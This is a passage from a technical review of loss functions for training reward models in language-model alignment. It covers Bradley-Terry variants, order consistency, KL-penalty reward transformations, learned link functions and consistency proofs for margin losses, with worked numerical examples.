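*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different fault in the standard loss. The size of the update to the network's final layer is the push on the gap multiplied by the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. If two pairs are equally misranked but the representations in one are ten times as far apart, that pair changes the layer ten times as much. A pair of nearly identical proofs, one with a fatal error, may therefore barely affect training.

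NormBT multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance between paired responses, divided by the distance for that pair. The weight doesn't depend on which response won, so the best reward gap for a pair fitted on its own is still the log-odds. Experiments with two small models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs compared NormBT with the standard loss, Llama 2's margin, NVIDIA's scaled loss and label smoothing. It improved reward models consistently, with gains of over 5% on RewardBench's Reasoning category. The drawback is that it gives more weight to pairs of near-identical responses, where a careless label is most likely to be random.

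Developers still use variants that did no better in the Skywork test. *AdaJudge* (2026) combines a temperature, a focal weight and the square root of the preference strength in one loss. None of the paper's three research questions concerns the loss, so its results don't show whether the combination helps.

Two papers that compare Bradley-Terry training with regression reached opposite results. *MASPRM* (2025) scores the intermediate steps of several AI agents working together, then uses the scores to guide a search for the answer. Training on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss beat training on numerical targets with squared error on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 9.6 percentage points with a 7-billion-parameter scorer. This evidence is useful because it measures success at a task instead of agreement with labels. But *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found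 that regression beat Bradley-Terry training by a large margin across many base models. It used the HelpSteer2 data, where annotators rated each response, and reduced the comparisons to a winner and a loser for the Bradley-Terry models. The regression models therefore had more information per response, so their lead is stronger evidence about the value of ratings than about the logistic curve.

Benchmark scores also predict the trained policy's performance poorly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using six reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter family. The reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Some reward models from other families, or trained on other prompts, did well on the benchmark and worse in PPO. A loss that improves accuracy by a tenth of a point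 may therefore make no difference to the final model. A loss may also train a better policy without improving accuracy, as adaptive scaling did for the simulated Hopper robot.

### The argument that order is enough

Sun and colleagues give a principled reason not to worry about the size of reward gaps. A developer uses the reward model to find good responses, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would lead to the same choices. Predicting the probability of each preference is harder, and the developer may not need to do it. The easier goal, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency, is for the learned reward to rank any two responses in the same order as the true reward.

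Nobody can observe the true order of the responses, so the model has to learn it from annotators' labels. The paper assumes that annotators choose the better response with a probability ξ that rises from one half towards one as the true gap in reward between the two responses widens. It then proves that a model that agrees with the labels often enough must also agree with the true order most of the time.

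The theorem's conditions are demanding. The model must agree with at least 1 − δε of the labels, where ε and δ are small numbers. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, that is 99.5%. Annotators must also be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. Even then, the theorem guarantees only about 70% agreement with the true order. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply to data like theirs.

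A simpler argument supports the same idea. If annotators are right more often than not on every pair, a model that learns the majority's choice for each pair has the right order. But the assumption that ξ depends only on the true gap rules out noise that varies between comparisons, and a developer who cares only about order still has to worry about such noise. In the earlier example with three responses, people judging the best one had a higher temperature, and the standard loss ranked it second.

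Since the goal is to order responses correctly, Sun and colleagues propose dropping the reward difference from the loss. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without access to the other response, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. When the classifier is a neural network, its loss is the separate cross-entropy that came last in the Skywork test.

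It did much better in their own experiments, which covered over 12,000 runs with six language models and two Anthropic datasets. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with adjustable noise. Each new reward model chose the best of 500 responses, and the existing model's noise-free score measured the improvement. The classifiers generally beat the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as label errors increased. But the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

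The noise level may explain part of the conflict with Skywork, whose labels were mostly clean. The source of the responses may matter too. Sun and colleagues drew both responses in a pair from the same model, so a response's chance of beating another chosen at random is a fair guide to its rank among responses to that prompt. The Skywork data mixed several sources and often paired the best response with the worst.

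### Same order, different policy

When the test is to choose the best of 500 responses, only the order of their rewards matters. Sun and colleagues' argument holds there, and they limit their claim to such settings. The argument fails when a developer has to weigh a difference in reward against something else.

The KL penalty is the most common case. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) compares raw Bradley-Terry rewards with a transformed version, log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. The transformation preserves the order of the responses but gives diminishing returns to higher rewards. Suppose three responses score −2, 2 and 6 relative to the reference, and the KL coefficient λ is 0.5. With raw rewards, training multiplies the odds of each response relative to the one below it by e⁸, or about 3,000.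 With transformed rewards, the factor is 55 between the first two and only 1.3 between the last two, so training mainly makes the worst response less likely and does little to favor the best response over the middle one.

The two versions can even rank different responses first once a developer adds rewards together. Suppose that, relative to the reference, response A scores 6 on helpfulness and −2 on safety, and B scores 2 and 1. A wins on the raw totals, 4 to 3, but B wins on the transformed totals, −0.44 to −2.13, even though the transformation doesn't change how either reward ranks the two responses.

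Uncertain outcomes raise the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the policy with the highest average reward generally doesn't have the highest average σ(Δ) against a rival policy. For example, one plan always earns a reward of 1, while another has a 30% chance of earning 10 and otherwise earns nothing. The risky plan has the higher average reward, 3 against 1. But its average σ(Δ) against the safe plan is 0.49, so the safe plan narrowly wins on that criterion, even though both criteria rank the individual outcomes in the same order.

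A model also has to do well on many prompts at once. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that no algorithm using only the order of responses can always choose the most preferred model from a given set. For example, the order alone doesn't show how much better a model's poems must be to make up for slightly worse code. The standard loss does weigh poems against code, but it bases the weights on how consistently people judge each.

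Even without a trade-off, the size of the gaps affects how fast a policy learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the responses the policy is likely to write. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward over the policy's responses.

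Suppose a policy writes response A half the time, B 49.9% of the time and C 0.1% of the time. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. Both rank the responses correctly and have the same range, but the second has about 200 times the variance, so the minimum training time is nearly six times as long under the first. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues sometimes got better results from a learned reward with high variance than from the true reward. They normalised the rewards first, so the advantage came from the relative spacing of the rewards, not their overall scale.

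### Learning the curve from the data

If the sizes of the gaps matter but the logistic curve may be wrong, another option is to estimate the function that connects gaps to probabilities, which statisticians call the link. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, assumes only that the predicted win probability never falls as the gap grows and that the win probabilities of the two sides add up to 100%.

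The method starts with the logistic curve and alternates between two steps. It fits the scores with the curve held fixed, then fits the curve with the scores held fixed. The second step uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. If pairs with gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2 have win rates of 60%, 80% and 70%, the last two are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average of 75%. It then joins the resulting points with straight lines.

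A learned curve can fit the earlier case that the logistic curve can't, in which 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 75% prefer A to C. It can reach 70% at some gap g and 75% at 2g. The relative sizes of the gaps then come from making the comparisons consistent with one another, not from an assumed relation to log-odds, though the overall scale remains arbitrary.

Yamasaki tested the method on simulated players whose results followed a curve with heavier tails than the logistic one, and on one season each of Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis. The method improved the ranking in most cases. With 25 simulated matches per pair, the rank correlation with held-out results typically rose by about 0.01. Win predictions for football and baseball improved only when there was little training data, while those for tennis, with 457 players, improved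 more widely. One update of the curve was usually best, because further updates overfitted.

Part of the improvement comes from predicting ties. The learned curve can be flat at 50%, which gives two players with different scores an equal chance of winning. Yamasaki therefore ranks players by the sum of their predicted win probabilities against everyone else. A flat stretch would be awkward for a reward model, because a policy's score could rise or fall within it without changing the predicted preference.

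A learned curve doesn't fix unequal noise either, because all pairs still share the same curve. In the three-response example, y2 beats y0 more often than y1 does, even though y1 is the better response, so every increasing curve puts y2 above y1. The method also relies on players who meet many opponents, whereas most responses appear in only one comparison.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, adapts the idea to language models by training the policy directly with an unknown link, and proves that the policy approaches the best one whatever the link's shape. The objective sets a fixed limit on how far the policy may move from its starting model, instead of penalizing the movement. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best within that limit, so the method also avoids the problem of scale. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) is another method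 for unknown links, and traces the problem back to duelling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins.

### What "Mind the Gap" proves

Sun and colleagues treat the order of responses as the goal and the loss as a means to it. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, for neural networks, getting close to the lowest possible loss doesn't guarantee getting close to the best possible ranking. This holds for any continuous loss that never rises as the gap widens, including the standard loss and the hinge loss.

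The proof uses two responses so similar that no network in the class can score them more than, say, 0.01 apart. If everyone prefers the first, the best network has a loss of 0.688. A network that scores every response zero has a loss of 0.693 and gets the pair wrong, because the proof counts a tie as an error. The losses differ by only 0.005, but the ranking errors are 0% and 100%. Making the responses more similar brings the losses arbitrarily close.

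A low loss still limits how many pairs can be misranked. Under the standard loss, each misranked pair has a loss of at least 0.693, so if the average loss is 0.1, at most about 14% of the pairs are misranked. The theorem matters when even the best network has a high loss, as it does on near-identical responses.

Mohri and Zhong show that a margin would restore the guarantee. If every network in the class separated every pair by at least γ, the excess ranking error under the standard loss would be at most the excess loss divided by γ. But a continuous network that reverses its preference between two prompts must have a gap of zero somewhere between them. They therefore put the margin in the loss, as −log σ(Δ − γ), which is Llama 2's loss with a constant margin.

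The paper calls a margin necessary for consistency, but adding one to the loss doesn't fix the paper's counterexample. The new bound includes an extra term for margins that the network can't reach. With γ = 1 and a largest possible gap of 0.01, that term alone is 0.99, so the bound still allows almost any ranking error.

They also prove an exception for finite datasets with unanimous, consistent labels. If the network can rank every pair correctly and scale up its scores without limit, driving the loss to zero removes every ranking error. With 80,000 pairs, though, the average loss must fall below 0.000009 to guarantee that no pair is misranked.

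Their last main result orders losses by how steeply they rise for wrongly ranked pairs. They divide the loss at K, the widest gap a network can reach, by the loss at a tie, subtracting the margin from the gap in both cases. A lower ratio gives a better guarantee. With K = 1 and a margin of 3, the ratio is 0.42 for a cubed hinge loss, 0.56 for a squared one, 0.70 for the standard loss and 0.99 for the tempered log with t = −1.

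The steepest losses are also the most sensitive to wrong labels. At a gap of −4, the cubed hinge loss with a margin of 1 has a gradient of magnitude 75, compared with 0.98 for the standard loss, so one wrong label can outweigh dozens of correct ones. In an experiment on Anthropic's human preference data, accuracy was 71.6% with DPO's logistic loss, 94.5% with IPO's squared loss and 99.7% with the cubed hinge. People disagree too often on such data for 99.7% to be plausible on new pairs, so the figure probably measures how well the model fitted its training labels, including the wrong ones.

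SA-DPO, proposed for practical use, makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between two responses, whereas APLOT gives larger margins to more similar responses. On UltraFeedback, SA-DPO ranked 79.0% of the more distinct pairs correctly, compared with 76.6% for DPO and 78.0% for SimPO, a variant with a constant margin. On the most ambiguous fifth of pairs, SA-DPO ranked 70.0% correctly, compared with 59.0% for DPO and 65.0% for SimPO.

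The Skywork scores only partly fit the theoretical ordering. The tempered log did worse than the standard loss, as expected from the ratios, but margin squared error also did worse, by 1.5 points. Unlike the squared hinge, margin squared error penalises gaps that are too wide, so the comparison isn't a direct test of the theory.
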